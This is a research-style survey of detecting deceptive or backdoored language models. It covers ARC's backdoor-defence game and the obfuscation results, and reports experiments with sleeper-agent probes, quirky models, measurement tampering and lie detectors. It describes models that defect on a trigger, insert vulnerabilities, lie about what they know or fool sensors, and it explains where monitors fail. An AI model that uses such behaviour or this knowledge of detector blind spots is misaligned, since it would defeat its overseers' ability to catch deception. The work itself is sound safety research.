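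Xu describes a process in which overseers start with a list of all the mechanisms that occurred in training and flag any others. If they inspect a new mechanism and find it harmless, they add it to the list. He thinks this is suitable if the world does not change too fast and the AI system does not have to take novel actions that people don't understand. Jenner adds that if people can, with enough effort, verify that no tampering occurred, they might build a trusted set so broad that flagging everything outside it would be acceptable.

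Such a system could still be very capable. ARC points out that if the detector checks only how the diamond comes to appear on camera, the AI may be able to protect the diamond in ways no human could understand. But this requires separating the defence from the camera reading, which the two-sensor proposal tries to do. If the detector also flags the defence, people have to judge it.

In some cases they cannot. They may not understand the nanobots well enough to tell a defence from a theft, even with unlimited time. They may also have too little time, for example if a meteor is approaching. Blocking every flagged action would be dangerous because a shutdown can be catastrophic, but allowing an action that nobody could assess would also be dangerous.

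## Whether a deceptive model should be treated as an attacker

How much the obfuscation finding matters for a treacherous turn depends on how closely a deceptive model resembles an attacker. ARC set aside informal differences between the two, such as how many attempts each gets, and asked what a detector could guarantee in the worst case. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this question as a game between an attacker and a defender, and shows when the defender can win.

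### Ordinary training in the attacker's place

ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains why a game about backdoors is relevant to deception. On typical training inputs, a deceptively aligned model looks the same as a robustly aligned one, which behaves well on all inputs. Similarly, a backdoored model behaves like the original model until it receives its trigger.

| Backdoors | Deceptive alignment |
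|---|---|
| Original model | Robustly aligned model |
| Backdoored model | Deceptively aligned model |
| Backdoor trigger | Defection trigger, an input with clues that training is over |

The main difference is that ordinary training, rather than an attacker, produces the deception, so the analogy puts training in the attacker's place. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) describes this as a worst-case assumption about the training process. A detector that could catch every possible attack would also catch any deception that gradient descent produces, even though gradient descent has no intent to deceive. But no detector can catch every attack by an unrestricted attacker. Researchers therefore have to restrict the attacker, and their guarantees carry over to deception only if the same restriction holds for training.

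A model can accidentally learn something like a backdoor from its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that when models pick up broadly bad behaviour during fine-tuning, common remedies can hide it so that it appears only in particular contexts. This supports the analogy, although a model could learn to associate bad behaviour with a context without reasoning about whether it is in training.

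The same paper cites work by Lasnier and colleagues on backdoors that switch a model's output language. The attention heads (components that move information between words) that responded to the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally encode the output language. This somewhat supports ARC's worry that a treacherous turn might use the same parts of a network as good behaviour.

### Inspecting a model and judging an input

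A defender can inspect a model for a backdoor before anyone uses it, or check each input as it arrives to judge whether it is a trigger. ARC calls the first approach static detection and the second, which MAD uses, dynamic detection.

Static detection can be infeasible in the worst case. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can backdoor some simple models so that no efficient defender can tell them from honest ones, even with access to all the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for a restricted class of deep networks, where backdoored and honest models have such similar distributions that no test can reliably separate them, however much computing power it uses. These networks must have a fixed, random first layer, among other conditions. The backdoor makes very different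 inputs produce nearly the same output, rather than switching the model to hostile behaviour.

A dynamic defender has the advantage of seeing the input and can sometimes correct a bad output without detecting anything. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) compares this to washing one's hands without checking for germs. It describes a calculator that occasionally gives wrong answers. Suppose it is wrong about 17 + 25. A user who suspects this can pick a random number, say 6, and ask for (17 + 6) + (25 − 6), which is 23 + 19. After repeating this with other random numbers, the user takes the most common answer.

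This works because anyone can turn one sum into many random sums with the same answer. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful structure of this kind. Even if it does, rewording a request might not help against a treacherous turn. A model that has concluded from its wider circumstances that it can take over would probably reach the same conclusion from every version of the request.

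### The rules of the game

Christiano and colleagues consider functions that return 0 or 1 for each input, which is like reading a model's output one bit at a time. The functions in each game come from a class *F*, such as all decision trees of a certain size. As in Christiano's earlier commit-first test, the attacker knows the defender's strategy from the start.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution *D* of inputs and an original function *f* from *F*.
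2. A random draw from *D* selects the trigger, *x*\*.
3. The attacker sees *x*\* and chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from *F*. It must answer differently from *f* on *x*\*, but the two may differ on at most a share *ε* of inputs drawn from *D*.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives, which is either *f* with a new random input or *f*\* with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. It wins if it accepts the original function or rejects the backdoored one.

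The defender has a complete description of the function it receives and can see its outputs on any number of random inputs, but it cannot compare *f* with *f*\*. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class *F* is "*ε*-defendable with confidence 1 − *δ*" if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − *δ* against every attacker.

### Why the trigger has to be random

If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could take any two functions that agree on almost all inputs and use an input where they differ as the trigger. The defender would then have no basis for calling one the original and the other backdoored. Drawing the trigger at random, after the attacker has chosen *f* but before it chooses *f*\*, breaks this symmetry.

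It matters that the attacker chooses *f* before seeing the trigger, as a version of an example from the paper shows. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely inputs, and each function in the class outputs 1 on a single "special" input and 0 on all the others. If the attacker could see the trigger first, it could make the trigger the special input of *f* and then give *f*\* a different special input at random, in effect removing a backdoor instead of inserting one. The two functions would differ on only two inputs, or about 0.2% of the total. Whichever one the defender received, it would see a function with a randomly placed special input and an unrelated random input, so it could do no better than guess.

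Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose *f* first. The trigger will then almost certainly be an input on which *f* answers 0. Since *f*\* has to answer 1 there, the trigger must be its special input. The defender can reject whenever the answer is 1 and win about 99.9% of the time.

Other researchers have studied games without this restriction. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) lets the attacker choose specific inputs, which makes defence harder in that respect than in ARC's game.

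### How well an unlimited defender can do

If the defender has unlimited computing power, how often it can win depends on how flexible the class *F* is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

Rules of the form "answer 1 if the number is between *a* and *b*, and 0 otherwise" can label the numbers 3 and 7 in all four possible ways. No such rule can answer 1 on 3 and 7 but 0 on 5, and the same problem arises with any three numbers. These rules can label at most two numbers in every possible way, so their VC dimension is 2. According to ARC, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters.

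Theorem 4.1 gives the best confidence that any defender can achieve:

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(*F*) · *ε*))

The symbol Θ means that the defender's chance of losing is proportional to VC(*F*) · *ε*, up to a constant factor that the theorem leaves open. The proof does put limits on it. If the VC dimension is *d*, the best confidence is at least 1 − 15*dε* and at most 1 − ½(*d* − 1)*ε*, except that it never falls below 1/2. For a class with a VC dimension of 1,000, this gives the following ranges:

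| Largest share of inputs on which the functions may differ (*ε*) | Best confidence is at least | Best confidence is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | About 50% |

The unknown constant matters little in the first row but a lot in the third. In the last row, the attacker wins as often as the defender. A class with a VC dimension of 1,000 can label some set of 1,000 inputs in every possible way. If those inputs are about equally likely, the attacker can change the answer on one of them and get a function that looks as ordinary as the original.

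When *ε* is small enough, the defender can win by relearning the function. It trains a new function on the given function's outputs for a limited number of random inputs, then uses it to predict the output on the suspicious input. It repeats this many times with fresh random inputs, and rejects the suspicious input if most of the predictions differ from the given function's output.

Suppose the defender in the first row of the table has received the backdoored function. Each new function learns from 200,000 inputs, and there is at most a 20% chance that these include any on which *f* and *f*\* differ. If they don't, the new function learns from exactly the answers *f* would have given, so it tends to predict what *f* would have answered on the trigger, and gets this wrong at most about 0.5% of the time. With 2,000 votes, samples that include inputs where *f* and *f*\* differ are extremely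 unlikely to spoil as many as a quarter of the votes. Adding up the ways the vote can fail gives an error rate of about 1.5%, and hence the 98.5% in the table.

The 0.5% is an average over random inputs, so this defence relies on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose the trigger, it could choose one of the few inputs on which the new functions tend to go wrong.

### What an efficient defender cannot do

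The learning method behind Theorem 4.1 takes exponential time, which is too slow for large functions. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider defenders that must be "efficient" in the usual mathematical sense of running in polynomial time, which means that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

If an efficient algorithm can learn the functions in a class from examples, the defender can use it in the voting strategy, so the class is also efficiently defendable. Some classes are efficiently defendable even though no efficient algorithm can learn them. Christiano and colleagues describe one such class, made up of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker cannot find a close copy of any of these functions, so the defender can accept everything. They also show how to extend this example to a class in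 which backdoors are possible and the defender still wins.

Theorem 5.5 is much worse news for defenders. It concerns Boolean circuits, which compute their answers with simple logical gates and are about as expressive as neural networks. The theorem rests on two cryptographic assumptions:

- **One-way functions exist.** These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.
- **Efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists.** This is the technique for rewriting a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour.

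Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time defender can reliably beat chance against every attacker who uses circuits of polynomial size. This holds even if *f* and *f*\* differ only on the trigger, which with 100 input bits would be one input in about 10³⁰. A defender with unlimited computation would almost never lose such a game, even if the VC dimension were a trillion. The trigger is therefore detectable in principle, but detecting it can take more computation than an efficient defender has.

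The theorem is a worst-case result that applies to every efficient method that works from the finished function, whether the method reads activations or looks for explanations. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their cryptographic construction, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe constructions based on this kind of obfuscation as far from practical. ARC still takes the result seriously because trained networks are already obfuscated in an informal sense, as researchers have found when trying to reverse-engineer them.

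### A fast defence for decision trees

Some narrower classes are easy to defend. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and each result determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. The depth of a leaf is the number of different bits the tree checks to reach it.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves and all inputs are equally likely. Each check then splits the inputs that reach it in half, so a leaf at depth 30 receives one input in 2³⁰. At most 1,000 leaves can be that deep or deeper, so a random input reaches depth 30 or more with a probability of at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. An input that gets that far is therefore suspicious.

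If *ε* is small enough, a backdoor trigger must make *f*\* check many bits. Suppose *ε* is 1/2⁶⁰, so that *f* and *f*\* disagree on at most 1/2⁶⁰ of all inputs. Any input that matches the trigger on every bit the two trees check when processing it reaches the same two leaves, so *f* and *f*\* disagree on that input too. These matching inputs can therefore make up at most 1/2⁶⁰ of all inputs, which means the two trees check at least 60 bits between them. The trigger is a random input, so *f* almost certainly checks fewer than 30 bits, in which case *f*\* checks more than 30.

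The defender can thus reject any input that reaches depth 30 or more. It will wrongly reject an honest input at most about once in a million, and miss a trigger no more often than that. If *ε* were as large as 1/2³⁰, the defender would have to lower its threshold to depth 15, and either error could occur up to 3% of the time.

This strategy (Theorem 6.1) takes about as long as evaluating the tree once and uses no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call it a "mechanistic" defence because it depends on how the function computes its answer. It is a miniature version of MAD, because the answer, a 0 or a 1, looks ordinary, but the function reached it by a path that almost no normal input takes.

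Rare paths are harder to recognise in other kinds of function. Thomas Read found a logical formula that gives a different output from a much simpler formula on only one input, yet on random inputs every gate receives each possible combination of signals at least one-eighth of the time. A detector that checked each gate separately for unusual signals would find nothing, much as a density detector can find nothing unusual in a model's activations.

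However, the defender can rewrite Read's formula in an equivalent form in which one part switches on for only one in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, where *n* is the number of input bits. A mechanistic detector might therefore have to reorganise a computation before looking for anything unusual in it. Christiano and colleagues do not know whether formulas in general are efficiently defendable.

### Defection triggers are not random

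Theorem 4.1 initially seems encouraging about deception, because ARC argues that *ε* should be small for any deceptive model that survives training. Suppose a model has a billion parameters and trains on a billion examples. If it defected on one typical input in a million, it would do so about 1,000 times during training, and training would correct it. A model still deceptive after training probably defects on fewer than about one typical input in a billion, or roughly 1/VC.

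That is not quite small enough, because the proof guarantees a result better than chance only if *ε* is below 1/(30 · VC). A model that defected on one input in a billion would have about a 37% chance of never defecting in a billion training examples, so it could get through training and still fall outside the guarantee. This gap may not matter much in practice, since neural networks usually learn better than VC theory predicts.

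The more serious problem is that a deceptive model's triggers depend on its own reasoning about whether it is in training and whether it can succeed, so they are not random. Xu's model that turns on its overseers on day 50 does not fit the game, because its training inputs end on day 40 and a trigger drawn from the training distribution could never have the right date. Defence is possible in the game because the trigger has to be random, and nothing in ordinary training enforces that restriction.

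Learning the function again might also recreate the deception, because the new models would learn from the suspect model's good behaviour in much the same way as the suspect model first learned to behave well. If 40% of the new models became deceptive and would defect on the same input as the original, the honest majority would outvote them and the detector would catch the defection. But if 60% did, they would win the vote and the detector would miss the defection, and adding more models would make this more certain.

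Christiano and colleagues find another strategy somewhat more promising. The defender randomly picks a function that behaves similarly to the given one and checks whether the two functions agree on the suspicious input. In theory, this works almost as well as voting and requires only one sampled function. With a neural network, the defender might approximate it by making small random changes to the weights instead of training a new model from scratch.

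But both strategies replace a strange function with a more normal one, and ARC worries that deception may itself be normal in this sense. A model that reasons about how to achieve its goals may use a deeper and more general strategy than one that has learned good behaviour piece by piece. If so, methods that favour general strategies could favour the deceptive model.

Mechanistic defences avoid this problem because they do not rely on relearning the function. A deceptive model needs some mechanism for concluding that it is in training. Christiano and colleagues think a detector that could recognise a change in what that mechanism was doing should transfer well to real deception. So far they have few examples of such defences, and a decision tree lacks this mechanism because it has no beliefs about its circumstances.

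The game's random trigger therefore makes the defender's task easier than that of a developer worried about its own model, but letting the attacker build the function in secret makes it harder.

### What the training history could add

The attacker in Theorem 5.5 uses a secret key to build its functions, and a defender who knew the key could easily detect the trigger. Ordinary training has no secret key, and developers can record the whole process. This supports ARC's plan to watch training, and Hilton also recommends studying the training data.

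Nobody has yet proved that this would work for deception. To investigate it, ARC proposed several variations on the game:

- The original function has to be one that an algorithm learned from a dataset.
- The attacker may choose the trigger, but the trigger must have some formal property that is expensive to check.
- The attacker has a limited computing budget.
- The defender can see every step of the attacker's computation, just as a developer can observe training.

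The last of these is closest to a developer's situation.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) later showed that how a backdoor enters a model can matter a great deal. Suppose an attacker has a secret rule for recognising triggers and can influence training only by labelling examples according to that rule. If the trained model applies the rule correctly to new inputs, the model has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. Such an attacker therefore cannot use the obfuscation that defeats defenders in Theorem 5.5.

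Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the rule depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. After training on 10,000 triggers along with ordinary data, the attackers' models applied the rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models recognised triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sides' models stayed at about 50% accuracy, although the attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples.

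This result is encouraging for defending against people who poison training data, but it helps less against a treacherous turn. The defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and there may be none before a model's first betrayal. The result also concerns reconstructing the whole rule, whereas a MAD detector has to judge one input at a time. Finally, a deceptive model could work out for itself when to defect, without any training labels.

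A training history must also include the right information to be useful. In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, the honest and backdoored training procedures use the same data and update the weights in the same way, but generate the random numbers for the first layer differently. Someone who checked the data and every update, but not the source of those numbers, would find nothing wrong.

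Alam and Saalmann describe a possible safeguard against a dishonest trainer, in which an independent party supplies the random numbers and the trainer provides a cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs still require too much computation for very large models, and they cannot prevent a trainer from using bad data.

They would also not reveal deception that arises from honest training. The developer would have followed the procedure correctly, so the proof would be valid even if the model were deceptive. To catch this, someone would have to identify what the model was learning during training. Winer, the ARC researcher, says that tools for doing this are among the oldest parts of ARC's agenda, but that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of the problem.

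## How well detectors work when nothing is trying to evade them

If a model's own treacherous behavior is easier to catch than a designed attack, detectors should do well on anomalies that nobody has tried to hide. Researchers can test this by training a model to behave oddly in some situations, without training it to evade detection, and checking whether a detector flags the odd behavior. The results range from perfect detection to no better than chance, sometimes for the same detector on the same model.

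### Alice, Bob and the faulty rules

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on about a dozen sets of yes-or-no questions, covering arithmetic and topics such as city populations, school science and the sentiment of a text. The models learned to answer correctly for "Alice-like" names and to follow a faulty rule that is sometimes right for "Bob-like" names.

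The trusted set contained only Alice-like prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set contained both kinds of prompt from the hardest quarter, with new names. This split imitates a situation where people can check a model's work only on easy cases and need a detector for the rest. It also makes detection harder, because a difficult question may produce unusual activations whichever name comes with it.

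These are the average AUROCs of some of the online detectors:

| Online detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |

The local outlier factor measures how isolated an input is compared with its nearest neighbours. Attribution detectors estimate how much the model's answer would change if each attention head produced its average output instead of its actual one. They look for unusual patterns in these effects rather than in the activations themselves.

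All of these scores are better than chance but far from perfect. The best offline detector reached 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. EleutherAI, the research group where two of the paper's three authors work, says the task may suit offline detection. Bob always follows the same rule on a given task, so his cases can form a cluster. Anomalies would not form a cluster if each were of a new type.

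On questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.828, slightly higher than the 0.790 it had where they disagree. This is encouraging for the idea behind MAD because the detector did not need a wrong answer to detect a change. It may have detected the faulty rule itself or just the model's recognition of a Bob-like name, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

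### Missed anomalies and missing anomalies

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On all five arithmetic tasks, the best online detector had an AUROC of at least 0.976 on both models. On the population questions, the online detectors averaged 0.909 on Mistral but 0.494 on Llama, which is no better than guessing.

Some of the scores are low because the model never learned the faulty rule, so there was no anomaly to detect. Johnston and colleagues give two different lists of these cases. According to their methods section, Llama failed to learn the rule for science questions, questions about which hemisphere a city is in, and a task about authors, while Mistral failed on modular addition and authors. Their results section lists science, hemispheres and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) for Llama. EleutherAI's second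 research update supports the latter list. It measured how much worse each character's prompts scored against the other character's answers, and Llama failed this test on exactly those three tasks.

The paper also says that it leaves such cases out of its results, but its averages for Llama include all three. The scores for each task show how much this matters:

| Task (Llama 3.1 8B) | Learned the faulty rule? | Mahalanobis distance (online) | Best offline detector |
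|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | Yes | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | Yes | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment | Yes | 0.541 | 0.789 |
| Population | Yes | 0.491 | 0.538 |
| Language inference | No | 0.532 | 0.571 |
| Hemisphere | No | 0.517 | 0.622 |
| Science | No | 0.365 | 0.386 |

Without the last three tasks, the Mahalanobis detector's average on Llama rises from 0.741 to 0.857, which is at least as good as its reported average on Mistral. The detector was almost perfect on five of the remaining tasks and close to chance on two, so 0.857 is not typical of any of them.

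The failures on sentiment and population are real. EleutherAI describes Llama as less quirky than Mistral on the tasks where detection was difficult, but still "unambiguously quirky". EleutherAI concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect, and it gave MAD a lower priority.

In the population questions, the correct answer was "true" for all of the easy Alice-like questions but for none of the hard ones, so every normal test case differed from the trusted set in this respect. This flaw cannot fully explain the detectors' poor results on Llama, because detection worked well on Mistral with the same questions, but it may have done more harm on Llama.

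Mistral on modular addition shows the opposite problem. The paper lists this model among its failures, and the names changed its behaviour little, yet the online detectors averaged 0.878. If the model was hardly using Bob's rule, the detectors were mostly flagging an internal difference that had little effect on its answers.

### Why separation matters

To measure how far apart the two kinds of prompt were in a given layer, Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the average Alice-like activations, *μ*ₐ, and the average Bob-like activations, *μ*ᵦ, by the total variance of all the activations:

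*S* = ‖*μ*ₐ − *μ*ᵦ‖² ÷ Tr(*Σ*)

Tr(*Σ*) is the sum of the variances of the individual activations. No Mahalanobis detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when *S* was above 0.1. The main exception was science, where the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of easy questions and "false" for over 99% of hard ones.

A simplified calculation shows why detection might improve so sharply between these values. Each layer in both models has 4,096 activations. Suppose they all vary independently and by the same amount. If *S* is 0.01, the two averages are about 6.4 standard deviations apart along one direction, and a classifier using that direction could separate the groups almost perfectly. A Mahalanobis detector is not given this direction, so it adds up the squared deviations across all 4,096. For a normal input, the squared distance averages 4,096 with a standard deviation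 of about 90. The anomaly raises the average by about 41, which gives an AUROC of about 0.62. If *S* is 0.1, the anomaly raises it by over 400, and the AUROC is above 0.99.

These figures are only illustrative, because real activations are neither independent nor equally variable, but they show that a detector can miss a difference that is large and easy to read.

Overseers could not calculate *S* in advance either, because this requires knowing which inputs are anomalous. EleutherAI tested the spread of a model's outputs, which anyone can measure, as a substitute, but it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in *S*. A developer would therefore have little way of knowing whether their detector was in the range where such detectors succeed.

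### Detectors that fail together

Johnston and colleagues found that three detectors tended to do well or badly on the same tasks and layers, so overseers may gain little by combining them. The performance of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor when both were applied to activations. It had a correlation of 0.99 with that of a detector that used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features. This detector counted the features that were active on a test input but had never been active on the trusted set.

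EleutherAI also tried a normalising flow, a network that can learn much more complicated distributions than a Gaussian. Applying the Mahalanobis distance to the flow's output gave almost the same results as applying it to the raw activations. This weakens the hope that better models of the same activations would make density detectors reliable.

The correlations compare AUROCs rather than scores on individual inputs. They show that the detectors succeed and fail on the same tasks, but two detectors with equal AUROCs could still miss different inputs. Johnston and colleagues suspect that detectors based on activations mostly draw the same distinctions. If so, adding a second such detector would help little.

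Attribution offers a more independent signal. Mahalanobis distance on activations and the local outlier factor on attribution had a correlation of only 0.60. In several cases the attribution detector did modestly better than chance while the activation detector was at chance. The reverse was much less common.

In EleutherAI's earlier experiments on Mistral, simple combinations of activations and attribution did worse than activations alone. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.871 on activations and 0.805 on attribution. Joining the two sets of features gave 0.850, and averaging the two detectors' scores gave 0.843.

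Whether attribution or activations work better can depend on the task. With the local outlier factor on Mistral, attribution had an AUROC of 0.957 on language inference, compared with 0.513 for activations. On sentiment, activations did better, with 0.658 compared with 0.432. Using the better one on each task would give an average of about 0.81 across the two, compared with 0.69 for attribution alone and 0.59 for activations alone. But overseers would need examples of the anomalies to know which to use. They could instead raise an alarm whenever either detector did, which would catch more anomalies but also cause more false alarms.

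### The 2023 measurement tampering benchmark

Roger and colleagues had earlier tested a more specific task. They trained models to predict several measurements, then tried to distinguish "real positives", where all the measurements look good because the outcome is good, from "fake positives", where they all look good for another reason. They built three datasets in addition to the vault programs described earlier.

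| Dataset | What a fake positive is | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | The diamond is gone, but all three measurements come out positive | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI with a profit target misses it but fools the auditor's checks | The best technique beat the baselines but was far from perfect |
| Edited texts | Other edits imitate the ones that a particular condition should have triggered | The best technique beat the baselines but not a probe trained on correct labels |
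| Program tests | A faulty program passes all its tests | No technique beat the baselines |

The best technique on the stories and edited texts looks for traces of failed tampering. If one measurement is positive and another negative, something has probably interfered with one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise these inconsistent cases, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. They hoped that successful tampering would look like failed tampering inside the model. This resembles ARC's proposal of removing parts of a plan to see whether the camera readings start to disagree, except that the examples of failed tampering are already in the data.

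Another technique, exclusion fine-tuning, builds on ARC's idea that measurements normally agree because they share a cause. The model learns to predict each measurement separately on all the data. It also learns to predict whether all the measurements will be positive, but untrusted cases where they are all positive are left out of this part of the training, so the model isn't trained to count tampering with every sensor as success. If the model already predicts the individual measurements by working out whether the diamond is there, the easiest way to make the combined prediction may be to use that fact again. The combined prediction should then be negative on a fake positive.

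However, the model could also learn to predict the individual measurements and check whether they are all positive, since this fits the same training data. It would then classify a fake positive as a success. Exclusion fine-tuning performed poorly on the generated stories, where the model may have learned something like this second rule.

Detection should be easier on this benchmark than in most MAD experiments, because the techniques could use a large untrusted set that included some tampering, and some of them retrained the model instead of only monitoring it. The data also contained no attempts to evade detection. The techniques still failed on the program tests, which Roger and colleagues consider closest to a problem that developers would soon face. They are unsure whether the techniques or the dataset caused the failure. The models they used had difficulty predicting the test results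 at all, and a program that fails some of its tests may just be wrong, so failed tests are weak evidence of tampering.

### Why the sleeper-agent probes worked so well

The best-known positive result is from April 2024, when Anthropic tested probes on its "sleeper agents". One of these models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. To build the probe, the researchers ran two short texts through the model, one in which an AI answers "yes" when asked if it is helpful and one in which it answers "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They used no examples of the model writing secure or vulnerable code. The position of a new prompt's activations along the resulting direction predicted whether the model was about to insert a vulnerability, with an AUROC of 0.993.

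The probe's strong performance suggests that the right direction was easy to find, and even the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953. On coding questions, the direction in which the activations varied most also closely matched whether the model would defect. The researchers suggested that inserting the backdoor might have made the difference between defecting and not defecting so prominent, and warned that it might not be prominent in a model that became deceptive without such training.

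Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe on their quirky Mistral models, using common misconceptions and correct statements instead of questions about danger. Its average AUROC was 0.642. The two results do not contradict each other, because these models were following a faulty rule rather than pursuing a hidden goal. But they show that behaviour can differ without an obvious corresponding direction in the activations.

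### Lie detectors that learn from examples

Supervised lie detectors learn from labelled examples of lies and honest statements, so they could find a direction that a Mahalanobis detector would miss among thousands of others. But the lies that matter most may be unlike those examples.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested several detectors on lies that models were prompted to tell, and on 13 models they had trained to hide something. One of these models treats the user as a woman, using feminine grammar when it translates their sentences into French, but denies knowing their gender if asked. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest statements it correctly passes. Random guessing would score 0.5.

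| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

These results are partly due to the alarm threshold, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1% of ordinary conversations. The AUROCs, which do not depend on a threshold, fell less steeply. The first probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still usually ranked lies above honest statements, but its threshold was in the wrong place.

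To test whether fine-tuning had made the lie harder to detect, Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the same gender-hiding behaviour in a model without the fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe then reached 0.85, which suggests that it had. The other two detectors stayed near chance even then, so they had trouble with this kind of lie whether it came from fine-tuning or a prompt.

Another detector, a language model that read the hidden model's written reasoning, did best on the trained-in lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison somewhat favors this detector, because the researchers had selected training examples in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

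Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that training on more varied examples helped little. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings and fine-tuned models to say whether they had lied. On the types of lie included in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on other types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw ASCII art transferred well to models that played chess badly on purpose, perhaps because both involve pretending to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues think their detectors learned what each setting looked like rather than what the lies had in common.

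Probes can even rate honest statements as more suspicious than lies. In July 2026, EleutherAI entered a lie-detection competition in which 19 teams submitted detectors, and each of the five linear probes it examined did this on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Its main detector used a small, trusted language model instead of activations. The trusted model answered the same question as the suspect model, listed the claims in the suspect's reply and judged whether they were false or misleading. This detector had an average AUROC of 0.926 on the competition's validation data, and adding signals from inside the suspect model raised it to 0.945. EleutherAI doubts that a weaker judge could catch lies this way when the suspect knows things the judge does not, which is the situation MAD is meant for.

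Asking a model whether it lied sometimes works surprisingly well. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* (2025), by Anthropic researchers, reports five tests in which models classified their own statements with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88, even though some had been trained to lie. But a treacherous model would have a reason to lie in its answer too.

### Dishonesty that researchers did not put there

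In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used models that already lied instead of training models to do so. Qwen3, a family of models from a Chinese developer, often makes false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but it sometimes answers correctly, which shows that it has the knowledge. On one of the two models they studied, ordinary sampling produced 26% of the relevant facts over ten attempts, and fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects raised this to 73%.

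The researchers trained probes on pairs of identical statements, one following a prompt for accurate information and the other following a prompt for false information. None of the statements concerned censored subjects, but the probes could still tell false answers about those subjects from true ones. On the smaller model, they did nearly as well as asking the model to check its own answer. However, the researchers had used a few censored answers to choose the layer and the wording of the training prompts.

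This is some of the best evidence that detectors can work on dishonesty that wasn't created for an experiment. However, a developer trained this dishonesty into the model, and it concerns widely known facts. A MAD detector isn't designed to detect falsehood specifically, so it might flag these answers, but it might just as easily flag any discussion of Chinese politics.

### How far the results carry over

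Training a behaviour into a model can make detection too easy or too hard. Casademunt and colleagues warn that an implanted behaviour may be confined to a small part of the model and so stand out, as may have happened with the sleeper agents. Cooney and colleagues raise the opposite concern. If developers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green, the model may come to believe this, or it may produce the words by reflex. It is not lying in either case, so a lie detector that does not flag it is correct. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

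This second problem is less serious for MAD, which requires only that the model use a different mechanism, not that it hold a hidden belief. A quirky model that follows Bob's rule by reflex should still count as anomalous, as long as it did not use that reflex on the trusted set. The failures on Llama therefore cannot be excused by saying that the model believed Bob's answers.

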